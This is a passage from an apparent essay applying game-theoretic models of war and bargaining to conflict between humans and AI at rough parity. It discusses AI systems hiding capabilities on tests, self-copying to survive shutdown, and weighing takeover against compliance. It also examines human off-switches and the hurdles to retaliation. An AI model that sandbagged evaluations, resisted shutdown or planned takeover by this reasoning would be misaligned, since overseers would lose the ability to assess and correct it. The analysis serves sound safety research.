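AI systems may also have a reason to do badly on the tests. Mohseni models humans who test an AI and then decide whether to halt it or let it continue. They would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they can't tell whether it shares their goals. A highly capable AI can give up something it values to look weaker than it is, and the test catches this with probability η (eta). If continuing is worth V to the AI, hiding is worthwhile whenever the AI gives up less than (1 − η)V to do it. With a test that catches 60% of attempts, a capable AI will hide unless it has to give up at least 40% of what it would gain by continuing.

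When this condition holds, every highly capable AI hides its strength, even those that share human goals, because humans would halt them too. Humans then can't infer from a low score that an AI is weak, or from catching it hiding its strength that it is hostile.

The result depends on highly capable AIs being fairly rare. If they were common, humans would stop trusting low scores and the pattern would no longer hold. The model also gives humans only two choices, to halt the AI or let it continue. In practice they might restrict it, study it further or offer it better terms. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt should not depend on capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable AI a motive to hide what it can do.

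Mohseni models a halt to AI development, not a war, but hidden strength could have the same effect on humans as Japan's hidden strength had on Russia. Humans who had seen only the low scores would overrate their chances and refuse terms they ought to accept. The AI side could correct them only by revealing its strength, which might provoke the halt it feared. Mohseni cites experiments which found that language models can already be made to underperform deliberately on capability tests, but these don't show that an AI would choose to do so for the reason in Mohseni's model.

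### When one side is growing stronger

A mistake about the odds should become obvious once the fighting starts. Powell cites Fearon's finding that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's strength and determination well. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 at least ten. Ignorance can't easily explain such long wars, nor would it easily explain a long war between humans and AI that continued until neither could function.

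Powell's alternative explanation is that the sides know the odds but can't trust each other to keep a deal once those odds change. Suppose humans have a 50% chance of beating the AI side now but will have only a 10% chance after the current period. There are five periods, including this one, each with resources worth 1. War would permanently reduce each period's resources by 20%. If humans fight now, they have a 50% chance of holding the remaining 80% for all five periods, which is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.0.

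If humans choose peace, the AI side can give them at most everything in the current period, which is worth 1. What humans get in later periods depends on how hard the AI side bargains once it is stronger. If it leaves them only what they could get by fighting at that point, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a period, peace is worth at most 1 + 4 × 0.08 = 1.32, and humans do better by attacking now. If it takes only what it could get by fighting, which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a period, humans keep 0.28 a period, and peace is worth up to 1 + 4 × 0.28 = 2.12, which is better than war.

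A preventive war is an attack made now because the enemy will be stronger later. The AI side has good reason to prevent such an attack by promising humans generous terms, and humans would accept them if they believed the promise. But nothing would hold the AI side to the promise once it was strong. In Powell's model, the most generous offer the AI side can credibly make is to take only its value for war, because it would fight rather than accept less. That offer is just enough to keep the peace with four later periods, but not with six or more.

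The less generous version may be more realistic for AI. In Mohseni's model, an AI with overwhelming bargaining power gives humans only what they would get if bargaining failed, or the minimum that keeps them working if that is higher.

Powell derives a general condition for the more generous case. If both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present, a shift of Δ (delta) in the odds leads to war when

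Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left-hand side is what the weakening side would gain by fighting now rather than later, and the right-hand side is what the fighting would destroy. The condition is the same as Δ > d/(1 − d), and this threshold is also the amount by which the two sides' estimates of their own chances have to exceed a total of 1 before disagreement rules out every deal. Both causes of war therefore weaken at the same rate as war becomes more destructive:

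| Share of resources war would destroy | Shift in the odds, or excess optimism, needed to rule out peace |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 0.11 |
| 20% | more than 0.25 |
| 30% | more than 0.43 |
| 40% | more than 0.67 |
| 50% or more | impossible |

On Powell's terms, then, a shift in power can't make war unavoidable if the war would destroy half of everything. But humans who expected to get only 0.1 × (1 − d) a period later on could still choose such a war. If it would destroy 90%, fighting now would be worth 0.05 a period to them, against 0.01 a period once the AI side was stronger. Because they would give up a whole period of peace, war would be worth it only if at least 24 later periods each counted as much as the present one. A preventive war of near-annihilation is therefore possible between rational sides, but only if the side losing power expects to get very little from a later peace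 and cares a lot about the distant future.

Goldstein lists some possible historical cases. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia's relative power from growing, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons. He expects AI to cause larger shifts in power, partly because AI systems improve steadily with more data and computing, sometimes acquire abilities suddenly as their training grows, and may come to improve themselves. These are reasons to expect more capable AI, but they imply a shift in the odds only if the AI side gains more from progress than humans do from their own AI tools.

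The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In the example above, humans can hold everything until the shift arrives, so a later shift gives the AI side more time to make peace worthwhile for them. Under Powell's more generous terms, humans would prefer war only if more than five periods followed the shift for every period before it. With ten periods' notice, that means more than 50 periods. This supports Goldstein's view that fast shifts are the most dangerous.

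The AI could also be the declining side. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it, or expected humans to build much better defences, would face the same calculation.

### Bargaining over the sources of power

Some deals would themselves shift power between the two sides. Goldstein compares a dispute over AI with the fighting over the Golan Heights in 1967, where holding the high ground would give either side a military advantage. He expects humans and AI to argue over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans may switch them off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even limited permission gives the AI side some extra power.

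He may be too pessimistic about this. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its holder stronger. They never fight as long as each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The stronger state asks for a little at a time, each time demanding the most the other will accept without fighting. War comes when a single concession makes the odds jump. Powell finds that if war would destroy a share d of the benefits, fighting is certain only if the jump is at least d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 when war would destroy 20%.

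If AI self-improvement came in small, predictable steps, the two sides could keep the peace by bargaining. Sudden new abilities would not meet that condition, and neither would a deal to remove a working off-switch, which is hard to do in stages. Even if peace held, humans could end up with almost nothing by agreeing to each step because fighting would be no better.

### Leaders and the cost of staying armed

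The calculations so far treat each side as a single decision-maker, but Powell also considers leaders who want to stay in power. Suppose human leaders control 90% of their side's resources while in office and 10% if they lose office. They have a 50% chance of staying in office if they make a deal with the AI side and a 90% chance if they fight and win. If each side is equally likely to win and war destroys 20% of the resources, war is worth 0.4 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.328 to the leaders. The AI side will give the human side at most 0.6, which is worth only 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.3 to them. They choose war, although humans as a whole would do better with the deal.

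Unlike disagreement over the odds, this cause can lead to war even when war would destroy nearly everything, but only if the numbers are extreme. With 90% destroyed, the leaders would still choose war if they had a 2% chance of keeping office after a deal, a 98% chance after a victory, and only 1% of the resources out of office. These numbers fit a ruler who expects an angry public or a rival faction to punish any concession to AI. Goldstein adds that leaders might start a fight with AI to distract from problems at home, as some scholars say Argentina's government did when it invaded the Falklands in 1982. AI systems that had taken people's jobs would be a convenient target.

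Peace can also become too expensive to maintain. Powell quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower seems to have believed the United States could deter an attack, but he worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely would "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship, and that the country might have to consider starting a war at the best moment.

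Suppose each side has to spend 0.15 of the total every period on defences against the other, leaving 0.7 to share. A war that destroyed 20% would leave 0.8, and the winner would no longer need the defences. With even odds of winning, war is worth 0.4 to each side, and no peaceful division of 0.7 can give both that much. If war would destroy 90%, however, the two sides would together have to spend more than 90% of the total on defence before fighting made sense.

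### Halting AI, limiting it or binding it early

While humans still control AI development, those who fear a shift in power can stop it instead of starting a preventive war. Mohseni models this choice with two periods. After the first, humans can halt the move to more capable and independent AI and keep their current deal. If they don't, the two sides make a new deal that reflects the AI's greater strength. Humans halt when the new deal would give them less than the current one.

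A halt can be a loss for both sides even though it destroys nothing that already exists. More capable AI might produce enough to make both better off, but humans can't be sure of getting their share. Mohseni shows that humans would not make such wasteful halts if the AI could commit in advance to its later terms.

Without commitment, the AI would have to care about humans almost as much as it is possible to care. Mohseni worked through an example with many combinations of how independent the AI becomes and how much bargaining power it gains. Its alignment, meaning the weight it gives to human welfare relative to its own goal, runs from 0 to 1:

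| Alignment of the AI | Combinations in which humans halt wastefully |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | none |

The percentages depend on the numbers Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. The surprising rise in the second row occurs because an AI that cares moderately about humans gives them a better deal in the first period, so humans have more to lose by letting the AI grow stronger.

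Halting AI development is most useful as an option before parity. As long as humans can stop development at will, they don't need a war to prevent a shift in power. Once an AI side could resist, stopping development would mean attacking it, so humans would lose the peaceful alternative when their motive for preventive war was strongest.

Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities may grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. By Powell's arithmetic, a limit could allow some progress as long as it kept the shift in the odds small or slow. But a limit is itself a deal about future power, and an AI side would want to escape it if it expected to achieve more of its goals by improving. Humans would also need to know whether the AI was obeying, which is hard if capable systems hide their strength. States that don't trust one another would worry that rivals were ignoring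 the limit.

Mohseni prefers devices that commit AI to future terms, provided that people build them while humans still have leverage. A later device would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. But an early device has to bind a party that may eventually outthink whoever enforces it. Laws have the same problem, including laws that would give AI systems property and other rights. If humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, which might not care about humans, or a constraint inside the AI itself. Mohseni counts such a constraint as a form of alignment, so commitment devices give humans time to solve the alignment problem but don't remove it.

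### Whether parity itself makes war more likely

Political scientists disagree about whether equal power keeps the peace. According to balance-of-power theory, two evenly matched sides hold back because neither can count on winning. Power-transition theorists think the danger is greatest when a rising power catches up with the leading one. Goldstein adopts their point that it matters whether the rising power is content with its position. A rising power that already profits from trade with the leader has less reason to demand new terms.

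In the bargaining model, equality makes no difference by itself. The bargaining range is as wide as the damage from war whether the odds are 50–50 or 90–10, and the thresholds in the table of destruction levels don't depend on the odds either. For Powell, writing in 1996, the danger lay in a mismatch between each side's power and its share of the benefits. Powell's 2006 paper states when a side is dissatisfied: war must be worth more to it than what it has now. The results for a war that would destroy 20% look like this:

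| AI side's chance of winning | AI side's present share | Value of war to AI side | Value of war to humans | Who is dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | AI side |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.72 | Humans |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | AI side |

The first two rows are both peaceful, even though the sides are evenly matched in one and very unequal in the other. When neither side would gain by fighting, neither can credibly threaten war to get more, so no crisis arises in which one side could misjudge the other.

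The last row is the closest to the present legal position of AI systems, which own nothing. A side that owns nothing is dissatisfied if it has any chance of winning a war. If its chance is 10%, war is worth 0.08 to it. If its chance is even, an AI side in this position would prefer a war that destroys 99% of everything to the status quo, because the war is worth 0.005 to it and the status quo is worth 0.

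An AI side that owns nothing would also be easy to satisfy. A share of 0.05 would be enough to avert a war with even odds that would destroy 90% of what is at stake. Powell shows that a satisfied side with full information always prefers to make the necessary concession. If humans give up 0.4 in the last row, they keep 0.6, while war would be worth only 0.4 to them. The AI side's lack of property therefore gives the two sides a reason to start bargaining, and war follows only if the bargaining fails for one of the reasons already described. The docile image of AI that Goldstein describes is particularly dangerous here, because humans who think that AI can't fight will see no need to offer it anything.

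An AI side without property might still have something to lose. If it wanted to keep running, it would already benefit from the electricity and computers that humans supply, and a war would put those at risk. How much this matters depends on the AI's goals, since a system that cared only about some distant project might regard its present situation as worthless.

AI could gain military power much faster than people change their laws and customs about who owns what. If so, humans and AI would probably reach parity with a large mismatch between military power and ownership. Humans could keep the mismatch small by handing over a share of what they own as AI grew stronger. But computers, money and land are also sources of power, so a large transfer could cause the sudden shift in the odds that leads to preventive war.

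## When each side fears the other will strike first

War can also break out between two sides that would both rather leave each other alone, if each believes the other is about to attack and striking first is better than waiting. An attack made for this reason is called pre-emptive, and the gain from attacking first rather than second is called the first-strike advantage. In a preventive war, by contrast, the attacker fears what the enemy could do years from now.

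In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other might shoot out of the same fear.

A little hostility can be enough to start a war in this way. Suppose that each side's decision-makers could be of four kinds, and that the other side can't tell which kind it faces. The numbers are invented:

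| Kind of decision-maker | Probability | Attacks if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 20% | anything at all |
| Nervous | 15% | above 15% |
| Cautious | 20% | above 30% |
| Calm | 45% | above 50% |

The hostile kind always attacks, so the chance of an attack is at least 20%. That is enough to make the nervous kind attack, which raises the chance to 35%. The cautious kind then attacks too, which raises it to 55%, so even the calm kind attacks. War is certain, although each side had an 80% chance of preferring peace. If the hostile kind were only 10% likely and the calm kind 55%, the nervous kind would have no reason to attack first, and the cautious and calm kinds would not attack either.

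A security dilemma exists when the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe and provoke a response. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, argues that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack.

Both conditions could hold between humans and AI. An AI system that copied itself to servers abroad might do so only to survive a shutdown, but the copies would also let it keep fighting after humans had cut the power to the original. Humans who put a remote off-switch in every data centre might only want insurance against accidents, but to an AI side the switches would look like preparation for a first strike.

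### Two games with different dangers

How much fear matters depends on whether an attack would pay even against a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that it would, at least under present law. In their model, each side either attacks or ignores the other. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. With the human payoff first in each cell, their game looks like this:

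| | AI side: attack | AI side: ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Human side: attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Human side: ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If the AI side attacks, humans get 1000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If the AI side holds back, humans get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, and the AI side faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1000 each, although each would get 3000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance does not help, because a side that is certain its opponent is peaceful has even more to gain by attacking.

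Changing one number makes it a different game. Suppose a surprise attack does so much damage that the attacker ends up with 2000 instead of 5000:

| | AI side: attack | AI side: ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Human side: attack** | 1000, 1000 | 2000, 0 |
| **Human side: ignore** | 0, 2000 | 3000, 3000 |

Each side still does better by attacking if the other attacks, but it now does better by holding back if the other does too. This is an assurance game, with the same structure as Goldstein's choice between total and limited war, so peace again depends on trust. If humans think the AI side will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3000q to them and attacking is worth 2000q + 1000(1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above 50%.

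The trust each side needs in order to hold back rises steeply with the gain from a surprise attack. If a successful surprise attack were worth 2900, each side would have to be about 91% sure that the other would not attack before it held back itself. If it were worth more than 3000, each side would attack even if it were certain that the other would not.

Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values, but that order depends on how destructive and risky an attack is. In their table the two sides have 6000 between them in peace and 5000 after a one-sided attack, so the attack destroys a sixth of the total. If it destroyed more than half, the attacker would get less than the 3000 it gets in peace, and the sides would be in an assurance game. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other analysts might model the situation that way. They chose the prisoner's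 dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest such problem to escape.

When humans and AI are roughly evenly matched, the assurance game often seems to describe their situation better than the prisoner's dilemma, because an attack is likely to fail or to harm the attacker. The prisoner's dilemma fits better when a surprise attack would disarm the victim before it could respond.

### Why AI as property could lead to conflict

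Salib and Goldstein expect the prisoner's dilemma partly because AI systems are legally property. An AI company owns its system's work and earnings, so any effort the system spends on its own goals is a loss to the company. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The company will therefore want to reprogram or delete the first system, as software companies routinely do with old products.

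A system that could plan ahead would expect the company to try to shut it down, and might resist. The law would then put courts, police and possibly armed forces on the company's side, so the system would have reason to treat all of them as opponents. The company gets the benefits of shutting the system down, while most of the risk falls on everyone else. Each side also has reason to make its attack as complete as possible, because a surviving opponent could regroup and hit back.

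Threatening AI systems with legal penalties would do little to deter them from striking first. A system that already expects humans to delete it has nothing more to lose by breaking the law.

Salib and Goldstein find a right not to be deleted too fragile a remedy. In their example, humans with a duty not to delete AI systems still make them work mostly for human goals. Humans then get 3500 and the AI side gets 1500, more than the 1000 it would get in a war. But if a one-sided attack had originally been worth 3999 instead of 5000, no such arrangement would exist. Humans would have to give up more than 1000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI side, which would leave them with less than 2999, when they could have 3000 by leaving the AI side alone.

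Even when the arrangement works, humans are safe only while they keep exploiting the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, the AI side could get 5000 by attacking them. The AI side would also have reason to doubt that the right would last, since humans lose something with every concession.

### Contracts in place of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or what they own. Corporations already have such rights.

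A contract against war would be unenforceable, because the winner would control or destroy the courts. But courts could enforce small deals, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Without enforcement, a sale is also a prisoner's dilemma, since the buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying. A court that penalizes cheating removes that incentive.

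Each trade in the model is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000. But trade can continue until one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000, so a side that expects more trades than that does better by keeping the peace.

That calculation treats a gain in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if the discounting is steep enough, no number of trades will suffice. If each trade is worth only 99% as much as the one before it, even an endless series is worth just 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. For the series to be worth more than 5000, each trade must be worth more than 99.94% as much as the one before it. The value of a trade can then fall by nearly 20% a year if the sides trade every day, but by only 0.7% if they trade once a month. The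 proposal therefore depends on frequent or valuable trade between partners who care about the future.

Even then, the fear of attack remains. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that repeated trade produces an assurance game, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. The amount of trust the sides need depends on how much they expect to gain by trading. With the payoffs for attack unchanged, it works out as follows:

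| Total gain each side expects from trade | Number of trades | Trust needed to keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 5,100 | 1,700 | 91% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | about 3,330 | 17% |
| 20,000 | about 6,670 | 6% |

Gains just above 5000 therefore make peace possible but fragile. Salib and Goldstein are optimistic because they expect the gains to grow much larger.

They also think the rights would help the sides trust each other. A law that grants AI systems property and contracts would be a focal point, a conspicuous rule that two sides can settle on without an explicit agreement. Passing it would signal that humans expected to gain more from trade than from war. Each completed deal would then add to the evidence that both sides keep their word. This addresses the distrust between two sides that both want peace, though a law that humans could repeal next year would be a weak signal.

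Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But peace may also lead countries to trade more, so the link doesn't prove that trade prevents war. A randomised experiment, which avoids this problem, found that giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks made them more likely to vote for peace. All this evidence concerns people, however, who cannot copy themselves or do without one another.

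Owning property would also make AI systems more powerful, since they could buy computers or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights only on the condition that AI systems don't use their wealth to increase their ability to harm humans. They would also withhold any right to self-improvement, unlimited copying or comprehensive privacy, because these could shift power suddenly or hide the shift. Small trades, by contrast, transfer resources gradually.

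### When there is nothing left to trade

The plan works only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of what economists call comparative advantage, this could last long after AI systems become better than people at everything. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

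An AI system might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that only wants to find prime numbers and never has enough computer chips. It can't use the same chips to find primes and control repair robots, so it pays people, who don't need chips, to look after its servers.

If the AI is short of energy, however, it would do better to seize the power stations and let humans die, because people need energy to survive and, by assumption, the AI gets more work out of each unit than they do. Whether trade keeps the peace may therefore depend on which input is scarce. Salib and Goldstein hope that a capable AI would end an energy shortage by inventing something like practical fusion power, but seizing power stations might be quicker.

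They also make an exception for the most capable AI systems, as Goldstein does in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, but they think a system would have to be extraordinarily powerful to qualify. It would have to win a war with little effort and almost no risk, before humans could destroy the resources it wanted. Or it would need so much time, energy and computing power that using some for one task never took any away from another.

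In Mohseni's model, if humans cannot hurt the AI, their only leverage is the share of its productivity that it would lose without them. Once that share falls below the share of resources humans need, trade can no longer keep them as well off as before AI. An AI could reach this limit while far less powerful than the one Salib and Goldstein describe.

The two accounts also judge trade by different standards. Salib and Goldstein compare it with war, while Mohseni compares it with life before AI. A weak human side might accept a deal that is better than being attacked but still leaves people poorer than if AI had never existed. Trade could therefore keep the peace for some time after it had stopped making humans better off than they were before AI.

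If both sides expect trade to end, they may fight before it does. The result for repeated trade holds only if the game has no fixed last round. If both sides knew the date when the AI would stop needing humans, humans would expect an attack on that date and want to strike the day before. The AI side could foresee this and strike earlier still, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier day. Uncertainty about the date would weaken this reasoning, but a public announcement that robots could soon run the whole chip supply chain might prompt it.

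### How the risk of shutdown affects the incentive to attack

The payoffs for attack and peace have so far been fixed numbers. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) derives them from how likely humans are to shut a system down and how much the system values the future. The model assumes an AI that does not mind harming humans and gets a reward of 1 for each time step it runs. A reward one step later counts for 99% as much to the AI (a discount factor of 0.99). If the AI complies with humans, there is a 1% chance in each step that they will shut it down permanently.

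Each further step of compliance is worth 0.99 × 0.99 times the one before, because the reward comes later and the AI may not survive to receive it. Compliance is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25, in total. If the AI takes over instead, it loses an amount C and gets no reward in the current step, but it is certain to receive its later rewards, which are worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. Takeover is therefore worth 99 − C, which is more than compliance if C is below about 48.75.

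Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which would give the AI a decisive advantage. Rough parity requires a different assumption. Suppose, as an extension not in his paper, that an attempt succeeds only half the time and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. Takeover is then worth 49.5 − C. With a 1% shutdown risk, complying is worth 50.25, which is more than takeover even if C is zero.

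The results change when humans shut systems down more often. The last column uses the extension:

| Shutdown risk per step | Value of compliance | Cost below which a certain takeover pays | Cost below which a takeover with even odds pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | never pays | never pays |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 | never pays |
| 5% | 16.8 | 82.2 | 32.7 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 | 40.3 |

An AI evenly matched with humans is less likely to attack because it might lose, but frequent shutdowns make an attack more likely because an AI that complies has little future to protect. The risk of losing is only a weak deterrent in the second row. An AI would gain by attempting a takeover with no downside if its chance of success rose from 50% to 51%.

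The model can also show how a security dilemma starts. Suppose an attack at even odds is worth 29.5 to the AI, after subtracting 20 for making the attempt. With a 1% shutdown risk per step, compliance is worth 50.25, so the AI has no reason to attack. If humans fear an attack anyway and raise the risk to 5%, the value of compliance falls to 16.8 and attacking becomes the better choice, so their response creates the danger they feared. With these numbers, the AI's choice changes when the shutdown risk passes about 2.4% per step.

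Saklakov reaches a similar conclusion in a model where humans choose between trusting the AI and striking first. If the AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, stable peace is impossible because humans expect an attack and try to prevent it. If the AI would lose by attacking, peace is possible, but only if humans know this. Humans who wrongly suspect a harmless system may still strike first. He also warns that checking a complex system's incentives may take more computation than anyone can manage.

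This is not a reason for humans to give up their off-switches. In the model, systems that comply risk being shut down, so raising that risk makes compliance less attractive. If humans used the switches only against systems that attacked them, the value of compliance would not change. But humans also shut systems down for ordinary reasons, such as having a better product. Storing a retired system and promising to restart it later might make retirement less threatening, if the system believed the promise.

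An AI also has more reason to attack if it is patient. If it is certain to succeed, loses nothing by a takeover, and faces a 1% risk of shutdown in each step, it attacks only if its discount factor is above about 0.91. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would not attack even if that risk were 50%. However, many of the tasks companies would like to give AI require long-term planning, so the most useful systems may also have the most to lose from a shutdown.

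### Whether more weapons, or equal weapons, keep the peace

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied how weapons affect this fear. They distinguish a predatory motive for attack, where a side would gain by attacking a peaceful victim, from a pre-emptive one, where being caught unprepared would be worse than joining the fight.

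If both sides know the payoffs exactly, more weapons always make peace easier to keep in their model. That result fails when each side has slightly different information and can't be sure what the other will do. More weapons can then help at first and do harm later, or the reverse. A table with invented payoffs for two equal sides shows how this can happen:

| Weapons on each side | Both keep the peace | Attack a peaceful opponent | Suffer an attack unprepared | Both attack | Trust needed for peace |
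|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 10 | 12 | 4 | 6 | peace impossible |
| More | 10 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| Many | 10 | 6 | −10 | 0 | 71% |

When each side has few weapons, it would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. As arsenals grow, the losses from even a successful attack outweigh the gains, and peace becomes possible. A further build-up makes attacking a peaceful opponent slightly less attractive, but it also makes being caught unprepared far worse than fighting back, so each side must trust the other much more before it will hold back.

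Chassang and Padró i Miquel also find that unequal military strength can help keep the peace when the sides are unsure of each other. Suppose two equal sides each get 10 from peace, 8 from attacking a peaceful opponent, 4 from a war that both start, and 0 from being caught unprepared. Each side then does better by holding back only if it is at least 67% sure that the other will too.

Now suppose one side is stronger. It gets 9 by attacking a peaceful opponent, 6.5 in a war that both start and 6 if the weaker side surprises it. The weaker side gets 3, 0.5 and 0 in the corresponding cases. The stronger side now needs to be only 33% confident that the other will keep the peace, because a surprise attack would not hurt it much. The weaker side needs about 7% confidence, because it would do badly in a war whoever started it. Peace can hold only while the stronger side gains less by attacking a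 peaceful opponent than by keeping the peace. If such an attack were worth 11, the peace would fail.

Rough parity between humans and AI could therefore be more dangerous than a moderate imbalance, even though equality made no difference to whether a peaceful bargain existed. How dangerous it is would depend largely on the weapons. A side whose computers go down first may be unable to use its own cyberweapons, so these weapons make a surprise attack valuable and waiting dangerous. Weapons that could survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate would make waiting less dangerous.

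## Whether threats of retaliation could keep the peace

Deterrence prevents an attack by convincing the other side that it would lose more than it gained. A side can do this by making an attack likely to fail, for example by protecting its power grid against hackers. It can also threaten to retaliate, even if it could not stop the attack itself. Nuclear powers rely mainly on the threat of retaliation, so each needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate severely after absorbing an attack.

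A threat of retaliation works only if the other side understands it and values what retaliation would destroy. The side making the threat must have forces that would survive an attack, be willing to use them, and know who attacked. The other side must also believe that it will be spared if it holds back, since otherwise it has no reason to.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the US research institute RAND, has studied when deterrence succeeds between states. In a talk summarized in NSI's *What Deters and Why* (2018), he grouped 12 variables under three questions: how motivated the attacker is, how clearly the defender states what it wants to prevent and what it would do, and whether the attacker finds the threat credible and intimidating. None of these questions covers whether the victim would know who had attacked, which states can usually take for granted but humans facing AI could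 not.

### When an attack would pay

Suppose one side is considering a surprise attack to destroy the other's means of retaliating. If it succeeds, the attacker gains G compared with peace. If it fails, the victim retaliates and the attacker loses L. With a probability p of success, the attack is worth pG − (1 − p)L. Peace is worth 0 on this scale, so the attack pays when

p > L/(G + L).

If the loss from a failed attack would equal the gain from a successful one, the attacker needs a better than 50% chance of success to come out ahead on average. If the loss would be nine times the gain, it needs more than 90%. Threatening still more destruction adds little, since a loss 99 times the gain only raises the threshold to 99%.

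The rule assumes that a victim who can still retaliate always does so, and against the right party. Doubt about either lowers the threshold. With a loss nine times the gain, and counting an attack that fails but goes unpunished as worth 0, the results are:

| Chance that a surviving victim punishes the attacker | Chance of success above which an attack pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% |
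| 20% | 64% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 8% |

Deterrence can therefore survive a fair amount of doubt about whether the victim would retaliate. But the victim must both trace the attack and dare to respond, so the chances of each have to be multiplied. A victim with a 20% chance of tracing the attack and a 50% chance of daring to respond has only a 10% chance of retaliating, which puts it in the fourth row.

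This calculation leaves out fear of the other side. The economist Daniel Ellsberg included it in a talk he gave in 1960. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined a "critical risk", which is the chance of an enemy attack above which a side would rather strike than wait:

critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) / (value of no war − value of being struck first).

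The two calculations fit together. Suppose again that success is worth 1 and retaliation costs 9, and that being struck first also costs 9:

| Chance of disarming the enemy | Value of striking first | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −9 | 100% |
| 50% | −4 | 44% |
| 80% | −1 | 11% |
| 90% | 0 | 0% |

In the third row, attacking a peaceful enemy would not benefit the attacker, but a warning that indicated a 12% chance of an enemy attack would be enough to start a war. Ellsberg pointed out that a side with a low critical risk might rationally strike after an ambiguous signal "of the sort generated periodically by any warning system".

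Some weapons lower the enemy's critical risk. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put slow, unprotected missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them, so they would add little to American retaliation. But they could do great damage if the United States fired first, so they would make waiting more dangerous for the Soviet Union.

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a Pentagon contractor's study based on interviews with former Soviet officials. Soviet officers had seen in satellite photographs that American missile silos were close together and relatively poorly protected, and they concluded that the missiles were for a first strike. An AI side might likewise conclude that human cyberweapons were for a first strike if it could easily disable them.

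### Surviving the first blow

In the 1950s many people thought that nuclear weapons had made war between the great powers irrational, almost regardless of the details. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disagreed, because only the weapons left after an attack could deter it. He quoted the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles would be mad to attack an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter put the chance of one of those bombers surviving at about one in a million, even if they were kept in very strong shelters at ten different places.

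He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. The last column of this table extends his list to humans responding to an attack by AI:

| Hurdle | Nuclear retaliation | Human retaliation against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Run safely and affordably in peacetime | Bombers on constant patrol are costly and can have accidents | Off-switches cost money and can trip by mistake |
| Survive the attack | Missiles need protection or mobility | Switches must work without a network the AI can enter |
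| Make and send the decision | Leaders and communications must survive | People need channels the AI cannot block or fake |
| Reach the enemy | Bombers need enough fuel | People must find the AI's computers, including those abroad |
| Get past active defences | Fighters and missiles shoot at the bombers | Hackers, guards or allied humans may protect the computers |
| Destroy a protected target | Shelters and evacuation reduce the damage | The AI may have hidden copies and backup power |

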